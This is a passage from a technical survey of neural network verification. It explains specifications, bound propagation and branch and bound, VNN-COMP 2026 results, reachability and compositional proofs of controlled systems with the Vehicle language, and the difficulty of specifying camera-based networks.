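# Open research directions in neural network verification: larger systems, generative models and the meaning of specifications

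## What does a neural network verifier prove, and how far have verifiers come?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods, the field of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish how programs behave. Here the program is a trained neural network, a function that passes a list of numbers through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear operations to produce another list. Developers usually judge a network by its score on thousands of test examples. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a property of the network holds for every input in a set, including the infinitely many that nobody will ever try. If it succeeds, it produces either a proof that the property holds throughout the set or a specific input that violates it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, similarly contrasts test scores with certificates that cover every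 input in a declared set.

Interest in the subject grew after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that imperceptible changes to an image can flip an accurate classifier's decision. *Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, extended a solver for linear inequalities to support the most common nonlinear operation in neural networks. It handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could, and its test case, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, is still the field's standard example.

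### The claim

Call the network f, and let it turn m input numbers into n output numbers. A specification, the mathematical statement of what the network must do, usually has two parts. The precondition P picks out the inputs of interest, and the postcondition Q states what the outputs for those inputs must look like. The verifier has to decide whether

for every x: if P(x) holds, then Q(f(x)) holds.

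*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the problem in this form and notes that both conditions are most often linear, such as upper and lower limits on each number. A verifier receives the problem as a query for a counterexample, which is an x for which P(x) is true and Q(f(x)) is false. It proves the property by establishing that no counterexample exists.

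The aircraft example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its prototype uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons in six layers. A network takes five measurements of the encounter between the aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. The software's designers also wrote down properties it should have. Under Property 3, the system must not issue "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. To verify this property, P restricts each of the five measurements to an interval, and Q is the condition that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. A counterexample would be five measurements within those intervals for which "clear of conflict" does have the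 lowest score.

The other standard example is local robustness, which came out of Szegedy's discovery. Take one input x, say a photograph. The network is robust around x if

for every x̂ with ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε: ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where ‖·‖ measures distance and ε and δ are small constants. For a classifier people usually replace the second half by the demand that the predicted class stay the same. The constant ε is often tiny. With ε = 1/255, each colour value in the picture may move by one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Yet an image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, and if each can go down a step, stay or go up a step, there are more than 10^1465 variants of that single picture. Testing them is out of the question.

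Cordeiro and colleagues divide the properties people verify into three kinds. Local robustness is a *geometric* property because it concerns distances between points, regardless of what the points mean. Property 3 of ACAS Xu is *domain-specific* because it depends on knowing that the first input is a distance and the second an angle. *Hyper-properties* require a guarantee for all inputs, not only those near known data, and typically compare several runs of the network. The classic example is global robustness, which requires any two inputs that are close together to produce close outputs. A classifier's decisions cannot strictly satisfy this unless they are the same for every input, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. One recent variant, confidence-based robustness, therefore requires robustness only away from the boundary.

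### A network small enough to verify by hand

Almost every network in this literature uses the operation ReLU(z), which returns z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. Consider a network with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x anywhere in [−1, 1].

The property to prove is that y never exceeds 1.5. A person can see at once that y is the absolute value of x and so never exceeds 1, but a verifier must prove the property by calculation.

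The fastest calculation carries an interval through the network layer by layer. The first neuron receives x, which lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1]. The second receives −x, which lies in the same interval, so its output also lies in [0, 1]. The sum therefore lies in [0, 2]. This is the simplest form of bound propagation, and it fails here because 2 is greater than 1.5. The bound is correct, since y never exceeds 2, but it is loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent. It allows for both to output 1 at the same time, which is impossible for any single x.

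We can now split the problem at x = 0. On the half [0, 1], the second neuron's input is never positive, so it outputs 0 and y lies in [0, 1]. On the half [−1, 0], the first neuron outputs 0 and y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every x, and 1 is below 1.5, so the property holds. This method, called branch and bound, computes limits and, where they are too loose to show whether the property holds, divides the problem into cases and computes limits for each.

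The example also illustrates two terms used throughout the subject, soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. Interval propagation is sound because its limits always contain the true values, but on its own it can end without an answer, as it did above. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. Splitting lets the verifier continue until it reaches one. If the property had been that y never exceeds 0.9, no amount of splitting would prove it, but a verifier that also evaluates the network at points it visits would soon try x = 1, find y = 1, and report a counterexample.

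For ReLU networks, splitting must eventually end because once the verifier has fixed whether each neuron's input is positive or negative, the network is linear within that case and linear programming gives the exact answer. The verifier only needs to split unstable neurons, whose inputs can take either sign across the allowed network inputs. But k unstable neurons can produce up to 2^k cases, and the general problem is NP-hard. For large networks, the leading tools are therefore usually sound but incomplete, according to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

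### How modern verifiers tighten the bounds

Modern verifiers avoid most of the splitting by starting from better bounds. They keep a linear formula in x for each neuron instead of two numbers. Over the range [−1, 1], the line (z + 1)/2 is never below ReLU(z). Applying it to both neurons of the small network gives an upper limit of (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2. The x cancels and leaves 1, the exact maximum, with no splitting. This works because the formulas preserve the fact that the two neurons read the same x with opposite signs, which the intervals lose. The line is still an approximation, though. At z = 0 it equals 0.5 while ReLU(z) is 0, and in a deep network such gaps pass into the next layer and build up.

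Any line αz with a slope α between 0 and 1 lies on or below ReLU(z), so the verifier can choose which one to use as a lower limit. With slope 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, it proves only that y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. With equal slopes, the x cancels again and the bound is y ≥ 0, which is exact. The bound therefore depends heavily on the slopes, and verifiers search for good ones with the same gradient methods that are used to train networks.

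*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on verifying neural controllers, explains a complication of splitting on neurons rather than on the input. Linear bounds treat each neuron separately, so the bounds on other neurons do not automatically take into account that one neuron's sign has been fixed. In the small network, suppose the first neuron is active, so that x ≥ 0, and keep the poor slopes from before. The limit is still y ≥ x, and minimising it over the original range still gives −1. The verifier can correct this by adding the case condition to the formula. Since x is not negative in this case, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the right-hand side, so y ≥ x − βx is also valid. With β = 1, the minimum rises from −1 to 0. The strongest current verifier, α,β-CROWN, is named after the adjustable slopes, α, and these multipliers, β. It computes the bounds for many cases in parallel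 on a graphics processor.

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) traced the methods of the time to reachability analysis, optimisation and search. α,β-CROWN still uses all three. It computes what values the network can reach, optimises the slopes and multipliers, and searches through cases.

### The 2026 competition

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Each task, or instance, consists of a network in the ONNX file format, a query in the VNN-LIB language and a time limit. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points,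 a timeout earns nothing and a wrong answer loses 150. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark, a set of related instances, receives 100 regardless of the benchmark's size.

In 2026, the main track of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances, and 13 tools entered. The 2025 main track had 16 benchmarks, and seven tools made the final ranking, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). α,β-CROWN won both years, scoring 2,344.0 out of a possible 2,400 points in 2026.

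| Tool | Score | Instances settled | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

The last row, from ninth place, is the most instructive. Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple as a deliberately plain baseline: it looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries linear bounds once, and never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples against the winner's 1,182, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. Breaking a network is easy by comparison, and most of what the elaborate machinery buys is proofs. (Some benchmarks leave out instances that simple bounds can prove, which exaggerates the difference. But ACAS Xu applies no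 such filter, and there SuperSimple managed 54 of 139 proofs.)

Verifiers have become much faster on ACAS Xu. The original run times ranged from seconds to days, and some instances never finished. The competition now checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, with a limit of 116 seconds per instance. Of the resulting 186 claims, 139 are true and 47 are false. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck each settled all 186, and α,β-CROWN needed only about two seconds for many of the proofs.

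The networks in the competition have from about 100 parameters, in artificial networks built to test the verifiers, to 138 million, in the well-known image classifier VGG-16. The VGG-16 queries range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of them, most in under half a minute, though three took more than 1,000 seconds. Parameter count is a poor measure of difficulty. One benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, and five tools solved every instance in it. On classifiers for the CIFAR-100 image set, which have under 4 million parameters but 3,072 inputs that can vary, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 40 of 200 instances. The overall figure of 94 per cent settled also means little, because nearly a third of the instances concern sentence classifiers with 128 hidden neurons.

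An experiment that Kaulen ran to construct one of the benchmarks shows the limit more clearly. He took six image classifiers trained specifically to be easy to prove robust and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Of the 60,000 tasks, 2,994 (about 5 per cent) timed out, using some 830 hours of computing without a result.

| Images and ε | Network | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
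|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In the first two rows, the wide network is more accurate than the standard one, but fewer of its decisions are proved robust. It may be less robust, or just harder to verify. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would be robust on 74.61 per cent of images and the standard network on 72.62 per cent. If none were, the figures would be 60.28 and 66.04 per cent. The experiment therefore can't show which network is more robust, even with the best available tool and a quarter of an hour per image. Ladner and colleagues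 report Kaulen's conclusion that complete verification is becoming a major bottleneck for work on provably robust networks.

The other columns show that easily verified networks are not very good classifiers. Those that withstand the larger CIFAR-10 perturbation misclassify more than 40 per cent of unperturbed images.

### What these successes leave open

Faster verifiers would help with all of this, and progress on ACAS Xu suggests that verifiers will get faster. Three further problems would remain even if every instance in the competition could be solved in a second.

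One gap is that the networks most people now use generate text or images, while the competition consists largely of classifiers and controllers. It includes transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but the benchmark devoted to them uses small image classifiers. Another benchmark, some of whose models also contain transformers, has image generators that draw a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. α,β-CROWN settled 20 of its 21 instances, proving 8 and refuting 12. Because there is no formula for "this picture shows a vehicle at ten metres", the benchmark's designers attached a second network that estimates the distance from the picture. A proof covers the two networks together and establishes that the estimate is near the requested distance, but not that a person would see a vehicle there. For text, the nearest equivalent is the benchmark of sentence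 classifiers, in which a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The proof covers only the small network that takes those numbers as input, not the language model.

As with the picture, the property people care about often has no exact meaning. ACAS Xu avoids this problem because distance, angle and speed are already numbers, but nobody can write down which of all possible images show a pedestrian. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the problem using the data manifold, the set of inputs that the network will actually receive in operation. A specification should cover exactly that set, but in most cases the set has no precise definition, so people use small regions around each training example instead. This substitute, local robustness, is popular because it is easy to write down. A proof of it covers almost identical copies of photographs in the training data, but not new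 photographs of other pedestrians.

The remaining problem is that a network is rarely a whole program. Until a new version came out in 2026, the query format allowed only a single network with conditions on its inputs and outputs, so people who submitted benchmarks had to adapt real applications to fit it. For example, databases can locate records with a tree of small networks, in which one network selects which of the others to run. Verifiers could not conveniently handle this selection, so the benchmark's designers trained one larger network to replace the tree, and the proofs are about the replacement. A benchmark on power grids needed sines and cosines to express the laws of alternating current, but the query language lacked them, so its designers built the equations into the network as extra layers. Another benchmark builds the motion of the controlled machine into the network in a similar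 way. These workarounds are sensible, but each needs an argument, outside the verifier, that the modified network faithfully represents the original system.

Even where no workaround is necessary, the proof covers only the network. Property 3 concerns one advisory at one moment. Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on the whole sequence of advisories, how the aircraft carries out each one, and how accurate the five measurements are. The function f does not include any of these.

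## How does a proof about a network become a proof about the system around it?

A network that controls a machine is one part of a loop. Sensors measure the world, ordinary software prepares the measurements, the network turns them into a command, and the command changes what the sensors measure next. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) represents the whole system as W(S(N)), where N is the network, S is the conventional software around it and W is a model of the physical world. The aim is to prove Φ(W(S(N))), where Φ is a property of the whole system, such as a car never leaving the road.

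No single tool suits all the parts. People can reason line by line about W and S, which consist of equations and program code whose quantities have meanings, but the weights in N have no such meanings, so a proof about them needs a neural network verifier. Researchers have tried to deal with this in three ways: computing the behaviour of all the parts together, rewriting the whole system as a single network, and proving separate statements about the network and its surroundings that can be combined.

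### Computing every state the system can reach

Reachability analysis starts from a set of initial states. The tool bounds the commands the network can give for any state in the set. It then solves the equations of motion for all those states and commands at once, up to the moment when the network next runs. This gives a new set containing every state the system could be in by then, and the tool repeats the procedure from there. If no set along the way touches the unsafe region, the system is safe for the period covered. Cordeiro and colleagues list CORA, JuliaReach, NNV and POLAR among the tools for this problem.

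These tools take part in ARCH-COMP, a yearly friendly competition that does not rank them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach were run on 12 benchmarks. NNV entered earlier rounds, but neither it nor POLAR took part in 2026. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the acceleration of a car following another. The leading car brakes suddenly, and the tools must show that the gap stays above a safe distance for the next five seconds, during which the network issues 50 commands.

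Another benchmark, VerticalCAS, covers some of what a proof of Property 3 of ACAS Xu leaves out. Every second, this related collision avoidance system gives a pilot one of nine instructions about climbing or descending. It consists of nine small networks, and the previous instruction determines which one runs next. The model includes the pilot, who can choose between several accelerations after a "clear of conflict" instruction. The system has to keep the pilot's aircraft from coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of another aircraft.

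The time windows are short, at 5 or 20 seconds for a cart on a spring and 10 seconds for a simple model of a car. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) put the usual limit at a few hundred time steps. Each computed set is slightly too large, and the excess carries over into the next one. CROWN-Reach slows this growth by keeping formulas that link each command to the states it came from, and by splitting the initial set into smaller pieces. A finite computation can give a guarantee for all time if a later set lies within an earlier one, because the system can then never leave the sets already computed. Some safe systems never produce such a set.

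### Turning the whole system into one network

Another option is the VNN-COMP workaround of building the rest of the system into the network. In the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, as Ladner and colleagues describe it, a network predicts how to run a grid for a given demand, and added layers compute how far the prediction violates four kinds of constraint: power balance at each node, line capacity, generator limits and voltage limits. The verifier has to show that the worst violation stays within a tolerance. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 68 of the 69 instances, proving 62 and finding counterexamples for 6.

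Nothing in that benchmark moves, since each instance concerns a single prediction. For a system that runs indefinitely, researchers train a second network, called a certificate, alongside the controller. A safety certificate V assigns a number to every state. Say it approves a state x when V(x) ≤ 0. The verifier then has to prove two things:

- Every approved state satisfies the safety constraint.
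- From every approved state, one step of the system leads to another approved state.

If both hold, a system that starts in an approved state stays safe forever, even though the verifier has examined only a single step. The cersyve benchmark consists of such problems, with two to six numbers describing the state. It combines the certificate, the controller and the equations of motion into one network with two output conditions. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT each settled all 12 instances, proving 6 and refuting 6. The networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, but the problems are not trivial, since the deliberately plain verifier SuperSimple found all 6 counterexamples but none of the proofs.

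A Lyapunov certificate is similar but establishes stability, meaning that the system settles at a target. Its value is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and must fall at every step. The LSNC-ReLU benchmark tests this property on a drone with four rotors that moves in two dimensions. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances (68 proofs, 12 counterexamples), and no other tool proved any.

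There is a catch in how the designers of LSNC-ReLU achieved this. The drone's real equations contain functions that many verifiers handle badly, so the designers trained a small ReLU network to imitate the equations and put that into the benchmark. The 68 proofs are about the imitation. Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry (2025), in *RampoNN*, include the difference explicitly. Their model of a physical system is

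next state = network(state, command) + ε,

where ε is the network's error. The method takes an upper limit on ε as given, so somebody else has to justify it. In their work, the controller is ordinary software with branches, and the physical system is the part that a network replaces. They also turn the requirement itself, written in a logic for quantities that change over time, into a network that scores how well a sequence of states meets it. A program with k branches has k^H possible histories over H steps. By bounding the score for many histories together, the method discards those that are certain to be safe, and it cut the time needed to find dangerous ones by up to 98.27 per cent. The guarantee again covers only H steps.

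Daggitt and colleagues (2026) object that learned certificates make the central part of the safety argument an unverified network. This seems too strong for cersyve, where the verifier checks the certificate over an entire bounded state space. A weaker version of the objection still applies, because nobody can read such a certificate and see why the system is safe, and the verifier doesn't check the step from "both conditions hold" to "safe for ever", which is argued on paper.

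### Splitting the proof in two

The compositional approach leaves the network alone and looks for a property ψ that captures everything the rest of the system needs from it. The proof then consists of two statements:

ψ(N) holds, and

for every function f: if ψ(f) holds, then Φ(W(S(f))) holds.

A neural network verifier proves the first. The second does not involve the weights, and people prove it in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Theorem provers handle induction, differential equations and probability, so Φ can cover unlimited time.

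The standard example is a car in a crosswind, which Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle*, adapted from an older problem by Boyer, Green and Moore. The car drives along a straight road of width 6, so if p is its position across the road, the edges are at −3 and 3. It also has a sideways velocity v, the wind has a speed w, and a sensor gives a reading s of the position. At each step these change as follows, with a prime marking the new value:

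w′ = w + g, where the gust g is between −1 and 1

p′ = p + v + w′

s′ = p′ + e′, where the sensor error e′ is between −0.25 and 0.25

v′ = v + c(s′, s), where c is the network

The network receives the new reading and the previous one and returns a change in velocity. The system property Φ is that the car never leaves the road, and the property ψ required of the network is

|c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s| < 1.25 whenever |s′| ≤ 3.25 and |s| ≤ 3.25.

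The formula comes from predicting the car's next position. In the last step the car moved from p to p′. If the wind and the velocity stay the same, it will move by the same amount again and end up at 2p′ − p. A good command cancels this, so it should be about −(2p′ − p), which is s − 2s′ in terms of sensor readings. The property ψ requires the network's output to differ from s − 2s′ by less than 1.25.

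To prove that the car stays on the road, let q = p + v + w. This is where the car will be after the next step if there is no gust. Suppose that at some moment |q| < 2, |p| < 3 and the reading s is within 0.25 of p. This is true, for example, of a car that starts in the middle of the road with no sideways velocity, no wind and a reading of 0. One step later:

1. The new position is p′ = q + g, so |p′| < 2 + 1 = 3 and the car is still on the road.
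2. Both readings are within 0.25 of the true positions, so both are below 3.25 in size and ψ applies.
3. The new value of q is q′ = p′ + v′ + w′ = p′ + v + w′ + c(s′, s). Since v + w′ = p′ − p, this equals 2p′ − p + c(s′, s).
4. Replacing p′ by s′ − e′ and p by s − e gives q′ = [c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s] − 2e′ + e. The bracket is below 1.25 in size, 2e′ is at most 0.5 and e is at most 0.25, so |q′| < 2.

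The conditions that held before the step hold again after it, so by induction they always hold, and |p| never reaches 3. Daggitt and colleagues carried out the induction in the theorem prover Agda.

The example also shows what reachability analysis can miss. Gusts can all blow the same way, so after t steps the wind can have any speed between −t and t. The set of reachable states grows at every step, so it never fits inside an earlier one. The position stays within bounds only because the velocity cancels the wind, and a person had to notice that q was the right quantity to track.

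### The embedding gap

The actual network for the car does not read positions in metres. Networks learn best from inputs of a standard size, so a line of code first converts readings between −4 and 4 into numbers between 0 and 1. Cordeiro and colleagues call such a conversion an embedding, e, and the conversion of the network's output back into meaningful quantities an unembedding, u. What the rest of the system deals with is the combination u(N(e(x))), which changes the proof from two parts into three. In the notation used for the car, they are:

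1. ξ(N): the network satisfies a property ξ about plain vectors of numbers.
2. For every g: if ξ(g) holds, then ψ holds for the combination of e, g and u.
3. For every f: if ψ(f) holds, then Φ(W(S(f))) holds.

A verifier can handle the first statement and a theorem prover the third, but neither suits the middle one. Verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary conversion code or about quantities that come in discrete kinds. Using a theorem prover would mean writing out ξ by hand, which may involve tens of thousands of inputs. This lack of a practical method for the middle statement is called the embedding gap.

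Cordeiro and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an input that can be "yes" or "no", encoded as 1.0 and 0.0. A query can require the input to be exactly one or the other, but the verifier then has to check two cases, and ten such inputs produce 1,024 cases. People therefore usually allow every value between 0 and 1, including values such as 0.005 and 0.97 that mean nothing. If the verifier proves the property for this larger set, the property also holds for the real answers. But if it reports a counterexample at 0.97, the network may still be correct on every input it will receive.

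For the car, the conversion is only a change of scale, but it already makes the property hard to recognise. Call the converted readings x₀ and x₁ and the network's output y. The limits of −3.25 and 3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Since a reading is 8x − 4, the quantity c(s′, s) + 2s′ − s becomes 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y − 4. A violation of ψ is then an input with

16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≤ 2.75 or 16x₀ − 8x₁ + y ≥ 5.25.

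These are the two queries that the verifier receives (Daggitt et al., 2025). A reader is unlikely to connect 2.75 with a road of width 6. If someone typed 1.75 by mistake, the verifier would prove a weaker property that lets the network miss the ideal command by up to 2.25 on one side. The Agda proof would no longer apply to the network, but both tools would still report success.

### What Vehicle does

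Vehicle is a specification language and compiler designed to prevent such mistakes. The user writes ψ once, in metres, together with the conversion. The compiler translates this into queries for the verifier Marabou, a statement of ψ for a theorem prover, and a loss function that rewards the network for satisfying ψ during training. Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out that without such a compiler, people write the property separately in three languages and judge informally that the versions agree.

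The largest network that anyone has verified entirely inside a theorem prover has a few hundred neurons. Existing representations of networks in theorem provers support only three kinds of operation, while PyTorch, the usual software for training networks, has about 3,500. Vehicle therefore keeps the weights out of the prover, although doing everything there would be more elegant because one trusted program would check the whole argument. The prover receives only a name for the network, the number of its inputs and outputs, and ψ as an established fact.

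The original version exported only to Agda. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) added three more provers and proved the car safe in all four.

| Theorem prover | How ψ enters the proof | Numbers | Looks up the stored verification result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agda | as a lemma that calls Vehicle | fractions only | yes |
| Rocq | as an axiom | real numbers | yes |
| Isabelle/HOL | as a named assumption | real numbers | no |
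| Imandra | as an axiom | real numbers | no |

The last column matters when somebody retrains the network. Vehicle stores a hash, a kind of fingerprint, of the network file that passed verification. Proofs in Agda and Rocq can use this record without rerunning the verifier, and a changed file will not match it. The advantage of the Isabelle version is that its theorems are explicitly conditional on ψ, so nobody can mistake the verifier's answer for something proved in Isabelle.

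Each export took fewer than 1,000 lines of code in the compiler, compared with about 60,000 for the links to training software and verifiers. Supporting four provers is useful because their libraries differ greatly. Agda's standard library, which has no agreed version of the real numbers, is enough for the car but not for a system described by differential equations.

### A device that doses an antibiotic

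In the most ambitious compositional proof so far, Daggitt and colleagues (2026) model a device that gives a patient repeated doses of the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the drug's current concentration and the patient's body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The property Φ is that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe, however many doses the patient receives.

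The physical model is a standard equation from pharmacology. A dose D contributes the following concentration after time t:

C(D, t) = D · kₐ / (V(kₐ − kₑ)) · (e^(−kₑt) − e^(−kₐt)).

Here V is the volume of blood, kₐ the rate at which the body absorbs the drug and kₑ the rate at which it eliminates it. The concentration rises to a peak at time t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ)/(kₐ − kₑ) and then falls. The device must wait at least t* between doses, so that every earlier dose is already past its peak when the next one arrives. The property required of the network is then

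current concentration + C(N(x), t*) ≤ C_safe

for every allowed patient state x, where N(x), the dose, must not be negative.

The proof is by induction over doses, assuming that the concentration has been safe up to the moment of a new dose. After that dose, what remains of earlier doses only declines, so it never exceeds its value at that moment. The new dose adds at most its peak concentration. The property ψ limits the sum of these two amounts to C_safe, so the concentration stays safe until the next dose, and the argument repeats. The Rocq proof takes about 1,200 lines because every step about derivatives, continuity and maxima needs a formal justification.

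The exponentials in the formula are generally irrational, so the verifier, Marabou, cannot compute with them. The specification instead gives Marabou fractions slightly above and below the true values, and the theorem prover, Rocq, proves that the true values lie between them. Marabou then proved ψ for a network with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, which Vehicle had trained from the same specification. As far as Daggitt and colleagues know, this is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous physical system with a neural controller is safe for unlimited time.

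It is a demonstration, not a usable device. The training data are simulated, and the model treats the whole body as a single volume of blood. The verified property covers only adults aged 18 to 89 with a temperature between 36.5 and 40 degrees, so it excludes a patient at 41 degrees. Φ is also only part of what a doctor would want. A network that always gives a dose of zero satisfies ψ and avoids an overdose, but it leaves the infection untreated.

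Samuel Teuber and colleagues had taken the compositional route before. They proved the system half in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine program steps with differential equations, and the network half with a verifier called NCubeV. Their guarantees cover unlimited time too. What they lacked was a mechanical connection: they combined the two results by hand, and no program checked that ψ meant the same in both tools. An error like 1.75 for 2.75 could have gone unnoticed. (Teuber has since joined the Vehicle project and worked on its Isabelle export.)

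NCubeV accepts polynomial properties, but Vehicle cannot yet use such verifiers because they do not support the current standard query format. Daggitt and colleagues therefore left out the ARCH-COMP problems, because the versions suited to a compositional proof need nonlinear properties of the network. So the evidence for mechanically joined proofs consists of two small examples, while the reachability tools have a shared set of twelve problems.

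### What can still go wrong

Vehicle translates ψ but does not find it. Choosing it usually takes deep knowledge of the problem, as Daggitt and colleagues (2025) acknowledge, and they regard this as familiar work for people who verify ordinary software. The choice has to meet two opposing demands, which the car makes easy to see. Let G be the strongest gust and E the largest sensor error. Repeating the derivation with these letters shows that the network may differ from the ideal command by at most

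3 − G − 3E.

With G = 1 and E = 0.25 this is 1.25, so the constant in ψ is the largest for which the argument works. A worse sensor lowers this limit, which reaches zero at E = 2/3. A network that violates ψ may still be safe, because the proof has to cover the worst function that satisfies ψ and the actual network may behave better than that. The designers of such a network still have to retrain it or look for another ψ.

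The two examples also call for caution because an engineer could almost build either controller from ψ alone, without a network. For the car, the formula s − 2s′ satisfies ψ exactly. For the antibiotic, ψ is a maximum dose that depends on the current concentration, and a line of code could enforce it. People use networks mostly for tasks where they cannot write down a good rule, and a network that reads camera images is the extreme case. Neither example shows whether a suitable ψ exists for such tasks, which is a harder question.

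The theorem prover checks the reasoning from ψ to Φ but accepts ψ(N) from Marabou and Vehicle without checking it, so a bug in either could invalidate the whole proof. Daggitt and colleagues (2026) accept this and argue that the risk of a mistranslation is low, because Vehicle's language is much smaller than that of a theorem prover. They also prove on paper that one stage of the translation preserves meaning, assuming that the compiler's type checker is correct. They hope eventually to import proofs from the verifier, so that the theorem prover can check ψ(N) as well. Even then, the proof would apply to the car only if its software computed the same function as the network in the proof, which rounding errors can prevent.

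All three approaches depend on W, and none of them can check it. Some errors in a model are only wrong parameter values. In the antibiotic example, with kₐ = 3.5 and kₑ = 4.5, a dose peaks at about 0.32 D/V. If the patient eliminates the drug at half the assumed rate, the peak rises by 40 per cent to about 0.45 D/V, and a dose that was just within the limit becomes an overdose. Designers can guard against such errors by using a cautious range of values, as the car's model does for gusts and sensor errors.

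Effects that the model leaves out are harder to guard against. Suppose the car has a perfect sensor and a network that follows the ideal rule s − 2s′ exactly, and the wind rises once, by 1, and then stays constant. In the model, the car moves to position 1, returns to 0 and stays there. If each steering command instead takes effect one step late, the car's positions are 1, 2, 1, −3 and −7, so it reaches the edge of the road on the fourth step and is well beyond it on the fifth. This happens even though the network satisfies ψ throughout and the Agda proof contains no mistake.

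## How can a network that reads camera images be given a specification?

The crosswind car and the antibiotic device have inputs with names and units, so people can say what the network should do with them. A camera delivers thousands of brightness values, and none of them means anything by itself. Suppose a driving system must detect every pedestrian. In the usual form, the requirement is

for every image x: if x shows a pedestrian, then f(x) reports one.

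The second half is easy to write, but a formula for the first half would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, so there would be no need to train a network.

### Why boxes of pixels are a poor substitute

Specifications usually approximate the data manifold with a small box around each training image. These boxes leave out most of the pictures a camera would take. They also include images that no camera would produce, and Cordeiro and colleagues point out that there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on those.

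A specification that gives each pixel a range of values can include pictures the camera would never produce. For example, suppose a dark bar, one pixel wide, slides from the left pixel of a two-pixel picture to the right one. When it has gone a fraction t of the way, the darkness of the two pixels is 1 − t and t, so the real pictures form a line. The smallest box around that line allows each pixel any value from 0 to 1, so it also contains (0, 0), a picture with no bar, and (1, 1), a picture with two. A correct bar detector would fail a specification that required the output "bar" throughout this box. A much smaller box around one picture avoids the problem but covers only a tiny part of the bar's movement.

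MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark, has the same difficulty at a realistic size. Its networks recognise 20 kinds of indoor object in colour pictures of 32 by 56 pixels, and the property to verify is that the answer stays the same when the camera moves slightly. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, use a dense three-dimensional scan to work out what the camera would see during the movement, then record the lowest and highest value of each pixel. These ranges form a box with 5,376 dimensions, although a single number describes the camera's movement.

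The movements are very small. Ladner and colleagues give typical limits of 0.00001 metres (0.01 millimetres) for a shift and 0.00025 degrees for a rotation. That rotation moves the camera's aim at an object ten metres away by about 0.04 millimetres. A box that covers a shift of 0.01 millimetres in each direction spans 0.02 millimetres, so covering one centimetre of movement would take 500 boxes for one object seen from one angle.

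### Putting a generator in place of the camera

For an aircraft that steers by camera, position and heading are ordinary numbers. Only the step from those numbers to the pixels lacks a formula, and a trained network can fill it. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a Cessna taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. (The first author is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of *Reluplex*.)

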